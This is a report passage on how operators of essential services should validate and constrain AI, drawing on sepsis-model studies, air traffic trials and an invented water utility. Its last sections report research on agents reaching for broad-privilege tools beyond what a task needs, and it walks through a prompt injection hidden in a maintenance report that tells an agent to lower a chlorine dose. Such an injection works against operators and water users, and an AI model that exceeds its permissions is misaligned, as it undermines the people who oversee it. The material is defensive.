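In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Ninety-five organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all tuned the model. It compared the systems using the score threshold at each that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

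| Health system | AUROC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The second version clearly improved on the first, whose AUROC at the same sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's setting of 37. The second version had its highest AUROC at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts were false there than at Oregon because sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth.

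The exclusions show how much a hospital's routines can affect the number of sepsis cases the model catches. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan, about 70 of every 100 sepsis cases remained, and the model caught 60% of those, or about 42 of the original 100. The same calculation for Emory gives 54. Speeding up laboratory results could therefore help more patients than improving the model.

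In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to a nurse's experience, because she has to decide about each alert without knowing which score will be the highest.

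### What must match and what may differ

A buyer should start by checking that the supplier measured what the buyer needs to know, because the definition of success can change the result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that the accuracy and advance warning of one locally trained model, in the same hospital, varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. The water utility's supplier might count a dose as correct if it is within 10% of what an engineer would have chosen. The utility needs to know whether the chlorine residual stays within its tolerance, so it would learn little from a score of 99.9% on the supplier's measure.

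The version, settings, any local tuning and the time at which the supplier counted a prediction must also match. The inputs must mean the same thing at both sites. Van Calster and colleagues explain that more careful measurement can make a model perform worse if it was trained on rougher data. The utility should therefore check the AI's doses again after it installs better sensors, as well as when old ones wear out.

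Some large differences between settings matter less than they appear to. In one hospital, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistical link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care, according to *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*. Simple scoring rules lost accuracy where their variables became less informative, but the machine-learning models were more stable. A buyer who compared only the data might have rejected those models unnecessarily.

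It is better to test the difference. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* describes a way to estimate how a model's performance would change if a new site measured its inputs differently. The water utility could apply the same idea in a simple form:

1. Take the records from the supplier's plant.
2. Alter one input to imitate the utility's own equipment.
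3. Run the AI again and compare the doses.
4. Work out whether the changed doses would breach the utility's tolerance.

Suppose the AI aims for a residual of 0.3 milligrams per litre. If the supplier's sensors read 0.02 too high, the real residual is an acceptable 0.28. If the utility's older sensors read 0.15 too high, the real residual is 0.15, which is below the utility's minimum of 0.2. The utility would have to replace those sensors or correct their readings before it could rely on the supplier's record. The plants could serve very different numbers of customers without affecting the doses, as long as the flow stayed within the approved range.

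This test works only for differences that somebody has thought of and can imitate. The supplier's data can't show how the AI would respond to a winter flood that never occurred at its plant, so the utility needs a trial on its own sites.

### The case for validating locally and repeatedly

Medical researchers have traditionally regarded external validation, which means testing a model on patients from another place or time, as the decisive test before deployment. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each hospital test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards. The hospital would first test the model on its own past records. It would then run the model silently, recording its outputs without showing them to staff (the shadow running that the next section describes),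 and adjust it if necessary.

They argue that many models depend on how a hospital works as well as on biology. Patients, treatments and records differ greatly between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, so if a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital performed equally well in all three, they write, that would need explaining. Staff also respond differently to the same advice, and only a local test can take that into account.

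*From bedside to bench*, a 2026 article on clinical prediction, defends external validation as essential for any tool used beyond the place where it was built, while accepting that researchers must repeat it as patients and care change. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues that a hospital that builds a model only for itself may be able to rely on local tests, but that a model intended for many hospitals needs tests at several of them.

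That seems right for essential services, where suppliers usually sell the same system to many operators. If local tests replaced external ones altogether, a supplier could sell a model with no record and leave every customer to discover its faults. A single site's history also contains few rare events. Another utility may have used the AI during a flood or a week-long heatwave, and its record could reveal a weakness that would not appear in years of local data. An outside record can help a utility decide whether a system is worth trying, but the utility still needs local evidence before giving the AI control of the doses.

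Repeating the tests becomes harder once people act on the AI's output. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents an illness, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. Conversely, Wong and colleagues' 2026 study defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a false alarm that prompted those orders could have been counted as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The water utility can partly avoid this problem because chemists can measure the residual whatever the AI recommended, although they can't observe what a different dose would have done.

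### When an operator lacks the data or staff

The main practical objection to local validation is that small operators can't do it. Van Calster and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If 3.3% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs roughly 3,000 to 6,000 stays to reach that number. A hypothetical small hospital with 1,200 stays a year would need two and a half to five years, and its supplier might have replaced the model by then.

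Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data, collected over a short time, can help adapt a model. That is plausible, but adapting a model takes less evidence than proving it works. Fifty local cases might show that an alert setting is badly wrong without showing whether the corrected model catches 50% or 70% of patients.

Small operators could also pool their test results. The four health systems in the 2026 Epic study each analysed their own records using a common method and combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. Water companies could do the same without revealing commercially sensitive data. But a pooled average may hide a site where the system does badly. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients, some of them very small. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the researchers estimated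 that it could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87 at a new site. Deaths at a new site could range from a quarter of the number the model predicted to nearly twice that number. A small operator should ask for the range as well as the average, and consider whether it could cope with the worst performance in that range.

A shared test centre could supply the staff and equipment that a small operator lacks. Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which supports the country's public-safety services, has worked with the testing firm Resaro since 2022, according to GovInsider's *AI for the frontline must be validated, not just deployed*. Resaro provides an isolated platform, with no connection to outside networks, where engineers can test AI for performance, safety and security. The article is largely promotional and gives no test results, so it shows that such an arrangement can exist but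 not how well it works. Even a good centre can only imitate local conditions, so an operator would have to give it accurate descriptions of its sensors, water and workload.

Suppliers are often better placed to do the work, since they can see how their system performs for all their customers. According to Sidley, the UN's draft driving rules gave manufacturers continuing duties, including monitoring vehicles in service and reporting safety-related events to the authorities. Medical suppliers in the United States often face a lighter test before sale. *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that they usually reach the market by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which doesn't require a trial on new patients. A small operator may have little power to demand more, but a group of them could write the same conditions into their contracts. They could ask for results from each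 site, including the failures, and for notice of every change to the model. Sheh and Stanley want NIST's guidance to help operators state such requirements in terms suppliers can act on.

If an operator still can't get enough evidence, it can approve the AI only for the conditions its evidence covers. A small water company with good summer records but hardly any from winter floods could let the AI set doses in summer and have staff set them by hand during floods. During the floods, the AI would recommend doses without applying them, and the company would compare these with the staff's doses until it had enough records to extend the approval.

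## Trials on site and how much they prove

The utility can gather its local evidence in stages, starting where a mistake harms nobody. It can replay old records, run simulations, test with real controllers, run the AI in shadow mode, use it live at a few sites, and then expand. CISA and its partner agencies recommend much the same order for industrial plants. They say operators should begin on equipment built for testing, move to realistic systems that are not in service, and use the working plant only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere. The agencies do not say how much testing is sufficient. That depends on how rarely the AI must fail, and a long trial without failures often proves less than it appears to.

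Before the trial begins, the utility should write down what counts as a failure and which results would stop the project, because a team that has spent six months on it can too easily explain away one bad week.

### Tests that cannot reach customers

In a replay, engineers feed the AI a site's past readings and compare its doses with those that staff chose. At one dose every 15 minutes, a year of records from one site contains about 35,000 decisions. A replay quickly shows whether the AI can read the site's data and what it would have done during last winter's flood. The engineers must use records that nobody used to train or adjust the AI, or they will learn only how well it fits the data used to develop it.

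The records also contain the chlorine residual that followed the staff's dose. If the AI would have dosed 20% lower, somebody has to estimate the residual that would have followed. *AI as an intervention*, an article on medical AI, recommends off-policy evaluation, a set of statistical methods that estimate from past decisions how different ones would have turned out. These methods have little relevant data if staff never tried a dose like the AI's. If a replay suggests that the AI would have breached the tolerance in conditions its approval is meant to cover, the utility should stop until engineers find the cause.

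A simulation can create conditions that the records lack, such as a burst main while one sensor is out of service, but its results are only as reliable as its model. NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, has worked with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to build a "digital twin" of its airspace, in which AI agents direct simulated aircraft. The project, called Bluebird, had ten million past flight records for developing the agents and calibrating the twin, Karp and Iannotta report in *Aerospace America*. In early trials, an agent directed historical traffic at 20,000 to 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above and then commented on the agent's work. Some controllers criticised the simulation itself, saying that an aircraft would not have entered at that point or that a sector had the wrong shape.

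The water utility's operators should get the same chance to find fault with its simulator. If the simulator can't reproduce last year's residuals from last year's doses, its results for an imaginary flood are weak evidence, and the utility should repair it before going on. The utility should also stop if the AI breaches the tolerance in any simulated condition that its approval would cover.

Next, engineers can run hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which they connect the AI to the same type of controller that runs the real pumps and simulate the water. These tests show whether commands arrive on time and in the right units, and what the controller does when a command is late, missing or absurd. CISA adds that virtual controllers can speed up the work when the physical effects don't matter.

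Project Bluebird's AI agents failed the radar exams that NATS's trainee controllers sit, according to CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with NATS researcher Richard Cannon. The test was easier than the real job. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that the team adapted a basic course that teaches the fundamentals. The team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the instructor, and it then sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon blames a lack of processing power and considers the design sound. He may be right, but a controller has to plan well at the speed of the traffic. The team was still adding bad weather to the simulation at the time.

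A failure on a test bench is usually easy to interpret, even though the bench lacks the utility's worn valves and real pipes. If the controller carries out an out-of-date command or accepts a dose beyond its fixed limits, the trial should not proceed until engineers have corrected the fault and repeated the test.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the AI works on live data while the utility records its outputs without using them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that no formal guidelines exist for such trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes huge variation in how hospitals run them and what they measure. A buyer told that a product has passed a silent trial should therefore ask how long the trial lasted, which cases it included and what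 counted as passing.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a fairly simple trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model predicted how long each child would stay for all 1,052 admissions to three heart services from January to June 2024. Clinicians never saw the predictions, so these could not influence when a child went home. The researchers compared the predictions with the actual stays and summarised the results by month. Each month had about 175 admissions, enough to detect a sharp decline in accuracy but probably not a small one.

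Shadow running is the first stage at which the AI processes live data, including delays and gaps that an archive may have lost. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, shadow running can assess accuracy on new cases, technical reliability, speed, compatibility with the hospital's data and likely ways of failing. It cannot directly show whether the AI saves staff time or changes their decisions. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team testing AI on chest X-rays hid the outputs from radiologists, partly to rule out automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The results helped the team choose settings and prepare a safety case, but could not show how much radiologists would defer to the AI once they saw its answers.

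Shadow running also hides how an AI's actions change the data it receives later. Suppose the dosing AI recommends slightly too little chlorine throughout the trial. Staff set the real dose, so the residual stays at a healthy 0.3 milligrams per litre, and the AI receives that reading every 15 minutes. Each recommendation looks only a little low. Once the AI controls the pumps, the residual will fall. Nobody can tell from the shadow record whether the AI will then correct itself or go on underdosing until the water breaches the tolerance.

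Project Bluebird's design for a shadow trial partly addresses this. For 2026, NATS planned to send live flight data to an agent, which would direct simulated aircraft in the digital twin while human controllers directed the real ones. The agent would then have to deal with the results of its own instructions, as calculated by the twin. Those calculations are uncertain because even the controllers don't know the exact winds or how fast a pilot will climb. The data would travel over a one-way link, so nothing the agent did could reach the control room. A water utility should want the same kind of link from its pumps to a shadow system.

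To decide which recommendations were wrong, the utility could also ask a chemist to judge the disputed doses without knowing which came from the AI. A difference from the staff's dose is a poor test, since the staff may have been wrong. The AI should not go live if it often gives no recommendation, or if the chemist finds 16 bad recommendations in a row, enough to use up the 4-hour tolerance.

### Live use at a few sites

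Live use at one or two sites is the first real test of how staff behave with the AI. They may check it less carefully after weeks without incident, or override it so often that it makes no difference. Live use also tests how well the AI performs on water that its own doses have treated.

A successful intervention can look unnecessary afterwards because the harm it prevented never happened. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can stop a driverless car's planned manoeuvre. If it does, analysts have to use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The water utility could reduce this problem by letting the AI set doses in randomly chosen weeks and staff set them in the others, which would also keep the staff in practice.

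A site with large tanks and an operator nearby is the safest place to start, but success there is weak evidence that a system will work at a small, remote site. The US Federal Aviation Administration chose a demanding place to start the trial of its new $875 million AI tool: three major airports around Washington. The tool recommends routes and schedules to air traffic managers, who make the decisions. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports that a local congressman, Don Beyer, objected that the agency was using his constituents as "guinea pigs".

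Operation Blue Skies, a cautious British trial over the north-eastern Atlantic, uses Google's AI to forecast where aircraft will leave condensation trails, which warm the planet. Air traffic controllers then tell some flights to climb or descend by up to 2,000 feet to avoid those areas. The trial covers the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28, with 20 to 40 test days in each, when traffic is light. About 10,000 flights should pass through the airspace during the tests, and controllers will divert 1% to 5% of them, according to the Los Angeles Times (*The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths*, 2026). Google's technical lead says this is enough to detect a reduction in trails across the whole airspace. But even a complete success would not show how controllers would manage the diversions on a busy summer day.

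The utility should return its pilot sites to manual dosing if the water falls outside the tolerance, if staff need more than the planned 45 minutes to take over a site, or if they have to step in and nobody can explain why.

Expansion then exposes the AI to sites with different pipes, sensors and staff, and creates risks that a pilot can't reveal. One faulty model can give bad doses at 40 sites on the same day, and sites that feed the same network may affect one another, as the operators in RAND's simulated power grid did. The utility should expand in small steps, each long enough to include difficult weather, and stop if a new site does clearly worse than the old ones. It should never have more sites on AI than its staff could run by hand, and it still has to test how many that is.

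### What a run without failures proves

Suppose that the AI has the same probability p of failing at every decision, and that one decision's outcome has no bearing on the next. The chance of n decisions without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a run is unlikely. Setting the chance at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

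If the true rate were higher than this bound, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in 20. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound, which also depends on what was known before the trial.

The utility needs about 3,000 decisions without a failure to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000, or about 4,700 if one decision fails. One site makes 96 decisions a day, so a pilot there would take about a month to reach 3,000. All 40 sites together could reach it in 19 hours, but there is reason to doubt a method that allows so short a trial, since those hours might include no bad weather. The utility should fix the length of the trial in advance, because a team that extends a trial until the result looks good will get a bound that is too low.

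A rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially reassuring either, since it still allows about four wrong doses a day across the 40 sites.

The same rule limits what Operation Blue Skies can prove about safety. If controllers divert 500 flights without a safety problem, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such problems is about 0.6%. With 100 diversions it is about 3%. No airline would accept either figure as evidence of safety. For safety, the organisers rely instead on established procedures that controllers already use every day to make such altitude changes. The trial is large enough for its purpose, which is to measure condensation trails.

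### Five storms are not 60 trials

An average failure rate may hide the conditions that matter most. Suppose a water utility's pilot site records 3,000 decisions without a failure, 60 of them during storms, when the river carries more organic matter. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1% for all 3,000 decisions. For storms alone, the utility has only 60 trials, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%.

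Even that is too optimistic if the 60 decisions came from only five storms. Within one storm the AI receives similar readings every 15 minutes, so if it handles one decision correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly too. In the extreme case, it gets every dose in a storm right or every dose wrong. The utility then has only five trials and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, so the utility can't rule out that the AI would fail in nearly half of all storms.

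The correct upper bound on the failure rate probably lies between 4.9% and 45%, but the utility can't locate it without knowing how strongly the decisions within a storm are linked. Counting storms rather than decisions is the cautious choice. The utility would then need 29 storms without a failure to bound the rate at 10%, and 299 to bound it at 1%. Recording the same five storms at all 40 sites would add many decisions but much less evidence about how the AI handles a different kind of storm.

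The same doubt applies to ordinary days. If the decisions within a day all succeed or fail together, a month-long pilot amounts to 31 independent trials, and its bound is about 9% rather than 0.1%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) collects several reasons why software failures come in clusters. The inputs that cause failures often lie close together, so a system that encounters one tends to keep encountering them for a while. A failure may also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely, or conditions may steadily worsen, as when an aircraft flies deeper into bad weather.

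The bound also assumes that the utility notices every failure and knows the circumstances. Salako and Muhammad show that a log that records only "success" or "failure" can lead even cautious analysts to dangerously optimistic conclusions. In their example, the log doesn't show whether the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. The utility's log should separate doses that were too high from doses that were too low. For each decision, it should also record the inputs, the version of the model and the weather, without which nobody could have separated the 60 storm decisions from the rest.

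### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

Some services need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that testing cannot demonstrate such a rate for complex software.

The calculation assumes an observer who knows nothing about the software beforehand. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives an even chance of another thousand. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must first see the software run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

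The argument also applies to much less demanding services. Suppose the invented utility will accept one breach of its chlorine tolerance in ten years across all 40 sites, or one in 400 site-years. After ten years without a breach at any site, it would have only an even chance of another ten. To show with 95% confidence that the breach rate is no higher than its limit, it would need about 1,200 site-years without a breach, or 30 years at all 40 sites, which no pilot can supply.

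Littlewood and Strigini also consider whether other evidence could fill the gap, such as results from testing and repairing the software until it becomes reliable enough. In their data from one command and control system, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units as testers corrected faults. This less than fourfold improvement took almost 12 times as much testing in total. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair improves reliability less.

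A supplier's good record is also weak evidence that its next system will meet its target. If all n of its earlier systems met theirs, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1) / (n + 2), or 92% when n is ten. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no agreed way to measure that resemblance.

Some later writers took the earlier paper to mean that there was a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) rejects that reading, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. It accepts that fast computers now make very long simulated tests possible, but it is then uncertain whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks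 the results catches every failure. The main conclusion still stands that nobody can have high confidence in some systems before they go into use. The owner of such a system can leave it out of service, accept the uncertainty openly, or set a less strict requirement, at least at first.

The utility can relax its requirement for the AI if fixed limits block gross overdoses and staff can take over within 4 hours. An AI failure then need not become a breach, so the utility can accept more frequent AI failures. It must prove that the limits and the takeover work, but both are simpler to test than the AI.

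### Combining earlier evidence with the trial

The 3/n rule does not use what engineers knew before the trial. Bayesian methods start from a prior, which states how probable each failure rate seemed beforehand, and update it with the results. But nobody can honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate, and when the data contain few or no failures, a prior chosen for convenience can largely determine the answer.

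Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less prior information. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that needs only a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". Many different priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence after the trial, so no hidden assumption can make the result too favourable. Strigini co-wrote the paper, and the method develops his earlier argument more than it contradicts it.

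When a trial has no failures, the method's guaranteed confidence that the failure rate is below a required level p is:

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the confidence before the trial that the rate is no higher than ε, and n is the number of trials. In the worst case, every system with a rate above ε has a rate of exactly p, the required level, where it is hardest to distinguish from a good system.

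Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles driverless cars would have to travel without a death to give 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers, who have about one fatal event in 92 million miles. A standard analysis by RAND requires 275 million miles. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, 69 million would be enough if assessors were already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than people. If assessors were only 10% confident of this, they would need 476 million, because the method assumes the worst about the remaining 90%.

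The same formula works for the utility. Suppose it wants 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 per dose. If its engineers are already 90% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, they need about 750 doses without a failure. If they start out 50% confident, they need about 3,000, and if they start out 10% confident, about 5,200.

This method is only as sound as the basis for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, the record of similar systems, and above all simple safety components that engineers can check by ordinary means. A fixed limit on the chlorine dose is one such component. But the utility relies on the AI alone to choose the right dose for storm water within that limit, and it has least reason to be 90% confident in that choice. If its engineers were already 90% confident that the storm failure rate was below 1 in 1,000 storms, the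 formula would let them bound the rate at 10% with 8 storms instead of 29. After five storms, it is hard to see what could justify that confidence. If the replay results helped to produce the 90%, they can't also count as trials, because that would count the same evidence twice.

The method also can't support a claim stricter than ε, however long the trial runs. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior for one question may be too favourable for another, such as one about the average failure rate, so analysts can't simply reuse it.

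Salako and Zhao found that if assessors doubt even slightly that the trials are independent, more trials without a failure will at first raise their confidence and eventually lower it. This happens because even a very good AI should fail sometimes. If it fails once in 100,000 doses, a million doses should contain about ten failures. If the record contains none, the test cases may have been too easy or the checker may have missed failures. In some cases, a few isolated failures would leave the assessors more confident than a perfect record would. The utility can address part of this doubt by adding some deliberately wrong doses to the shadow record and seeing whether its checker finds them.

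### What an update does to the count

All these calculations apply to one version of the AI. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a claim about reliability only if it was done on the same version of the software. If the supplier installs a new model after the utility has recorded 2,900 doses without a failure, the count used in the 3/n rule restarts at zero.

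Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an update that corrects a known fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make the software. The usual way to gain confidence in a correction is to run the corrected software for a long time without trouble.

Zhao and colleagues show how miles driven by an old version of a driverless car might still count as evidence for a new one. In their example, assessors have 69 million miles without a death on the old version, enough for their original claim. If they were certain that the new version was no worse, they would need no more miles. At 99% confidence they need about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. The new version can need more because the assessors started with strong evidence that the old version was very safe, but have only a weaker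 belief that the new one is no worse.

If the utility's old version had already completed its 750 doses, the same method gives about 200 more after an update at 99% confidence, and about 1,900 at 80%. Replaying the old records through the new model is an easy way to look for obvious harm. But 99% would be hard to justify from a replay alone, since it can't show how the model responds to water it has dosed itself.

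A change of season raises a similar problem even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has completed its winter trials and will now drive in summer. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The utility can't use this reasoning to apply summer evidence to winter, since it has no grounds for believing that winter floods are easier.

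Some AI systems continue to learn while in use, so their behaviour may change every day. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, notes that the owner of such a system would have to show that every possible change was safe. The report considers this infeasible in most cases and generally assumes that a system stops learning before it goes into service. For its count to be meaningful, a utility should require its supplier to stop the system learning before it goes into service, and should have the version number logged with every dose.

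## Limiting what the AI can do

The water utility will still have some doubt about its AI after the trials, especially about how it performs in storms. Enforced limits make that doubt easier to accept, but the utility must first work out everything the AI can do and decide how much of it to allow.

In August 2026 Thapa and colleagues proposed "bounded deployment" as the default for AI actions in critical infrastructure that are high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible. An operator would restrict the AI's authority, its connections to other systems and how far the effects of an error could spread. To do this, the operator would use narrow permissions, checks between the AI and its tools, isolation, human approval and ways to undo a change. The proposal is part of a research agenda, so it includes no tested design, but most of these measures already exist.

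### Listing every action

The utility should start its list of what the AI can do from what the AI's accounts and network connections permit, which may be much more than the supplier describes. Thapa and colleagues suggest specifying what an AI may observe, recommend, modify or actuate (move physical equipment). The dosing AI observes sensor readings and actuates the chlorine pumps. If its account can also edit the site's settings, the list should include "modify the alarm thresholds", even if the AI has never done it.

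The utility should then follow each connection into the next system. Suppose the AI can't operate a valve but can open a maintenance ticket. A scheduling program turns urgent tickets into work orders, and a contractor closes the valve the next morning. The AI can therefore get a valve closed by opening a ticket.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by several agents in one organisation may add up to something nobody intended. At the utility, one agent might be able to edit the dosing tables that staff use, while another could switch a site from AI dosing to table dosing. Together they could set a dose, which neither could do alone. The utility therefore needs one list of permissions for all its AI systems.

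### Assigning each action to a class

For each action, the utility should ask what would happen if the AI took it at the worst possible moment, and whether staff could reverse it within the impact tolerance. The utility then uses the answers to put the action into one of four classes. The table shows how the invented utility might classify its dosing AI's actions.

| Class | Actions | What enforces the class |
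|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Changing a limit, an alarm or a log; operating a valve; installing software | The AI's account has no permission, and no connected system will do it on the AI's behalf |
| Allowed within bounds | Setting a site's dose up to 3.0 milligrams per litre, at a limited speed | The controller at the site |
| Allowed after approval | Setting a dose between 3.0 and 3.5 milligrams per litre; lowering the dose at more than 6 sites within an hour | The controllers wait for an operator's confirmation, which the AI's account cannot give |
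| Allowed freely | Reading sensor data; drafting the monthly report | A read-only account and a separate folder for drafts |

The "within bounds" class only works for actions that a simple device can check against a number. A controller can compare a dose with a limit of 3.0, but it can't judge whether a maintenance plan is sensible. A recommendation that staff will act on quickly belongs in the approval class, because a hurried operator may carry it out without further thought. Any unlisted action should be forbidden until somebody classifies it.

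The 6-site rule exists because 40 small changes, each within its own bounds, could together weaken disinfection across the whole network. The number 6 matches the number of operators on shift.

### Why a written instruction is not a limit

An instruction such as "never raise the dose above 3.0" may influence a language model, but it doesn't prevent the model from exceeding that limit. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents use more power than a task needs. They gave 11 language models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could complete it. Six of the models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks. The worst did so in 65%, while the best three stayed below 10%. Tasks involving computing infrastructure had some of the highest rates.

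The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. GPT-5.2, one of the more careful models, went straight to a broad tool in only 5 tasks. In 13 tasks it tried one narrow tool before switching to a broad one, and in 35 it tried two. Instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection once tools began to fail. Newer models may do better, but the pattern matters to operators because connections also fail in storms and power cuts, when a wrong action could do the most harm.

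Training works better than instructions. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the authority each task required. The share of test runs it completed safely rose from 64% to 98%, and errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They conclude that such training is a useful extra layer but doesn't replace permission checks and isolation. An error rate of about one in 127 is far too high for an action the utility has forbidden.

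Agents have also exceeded written limits in real incidents, as several AI companies disclosed during 2026.

### One-way data export

The strongest limit is to give the AI no route to the equipment. CISA and its partner agencies recommend that the control network push data out to the AI, so the AI never has a standing connection into it. Where data must cross into business systems, they advise one-way transfer through an audited holding area.

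A data diode uses hardware to let data flow only out of the plant. It has a transmitter on the plant's side, a receiver on the other side and no return path, so no software fault or stolen password can make it carry a command back. A firewall can also block return traffic, but it depends on settings that somebody may change.

One-way export suits forecasting, advice and shadow running, though it doesn't stop people from acting on bad advice. If the AI sets doses directly, the utility has to open a return path, which should be as narrow as possible. Here, each site needs to accept only one number from the AI, the requested dose, and can reject everything else.

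### Narrow credentials and permissions for agents

A credential, such as a password or digital key, determines what the AI can do once it has a connection. The dosing AI should have a separate credential for each site, so that someone who steals one can affect only that site. Each credential should let the AI write only the requested dose. If it also lets the AI edit the 3.0 ceiling, the ceiling isn't an enforced limit. CISA also wants operators to log the AI under an identity distinct from that of any person or ordinary machine, so that investigators can tell who did what.

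Language-model agents are harder to restrict because they choose among many tools as they work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to every tool, including those its current task doesn't require. The number of tools is also growing quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on other systems.

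A review of 89 sources argues that an operator should authorise each tool call separately, at the moment the agent makes it. A program between the agent and its tools, called a policy enforcement point, permits or refuses the call. The program should check whose authority the agent is using, for what task, on which system and with what values.

For example, an engineer at the utility asks an agent to summarise last week's maintenance reports. An attacker has hidden a sentence in one report telling the agent to lower the dose at site 12. This is a prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads as data works as a command. If the agent holds a broad credential, it may lower the dose. With an enforcement point, the call fails even if the agent has been fooled, because the engineer asked for a summary and never delegated authority over doses.

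The timing of a check also matters, because a filter on the agent's final output may run after the agent has already changed something. Sharma and Shah (2026) make this point in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a draft design without test results. They also propose that when one agent passes work to another, the second should never receive more authority than the first had.

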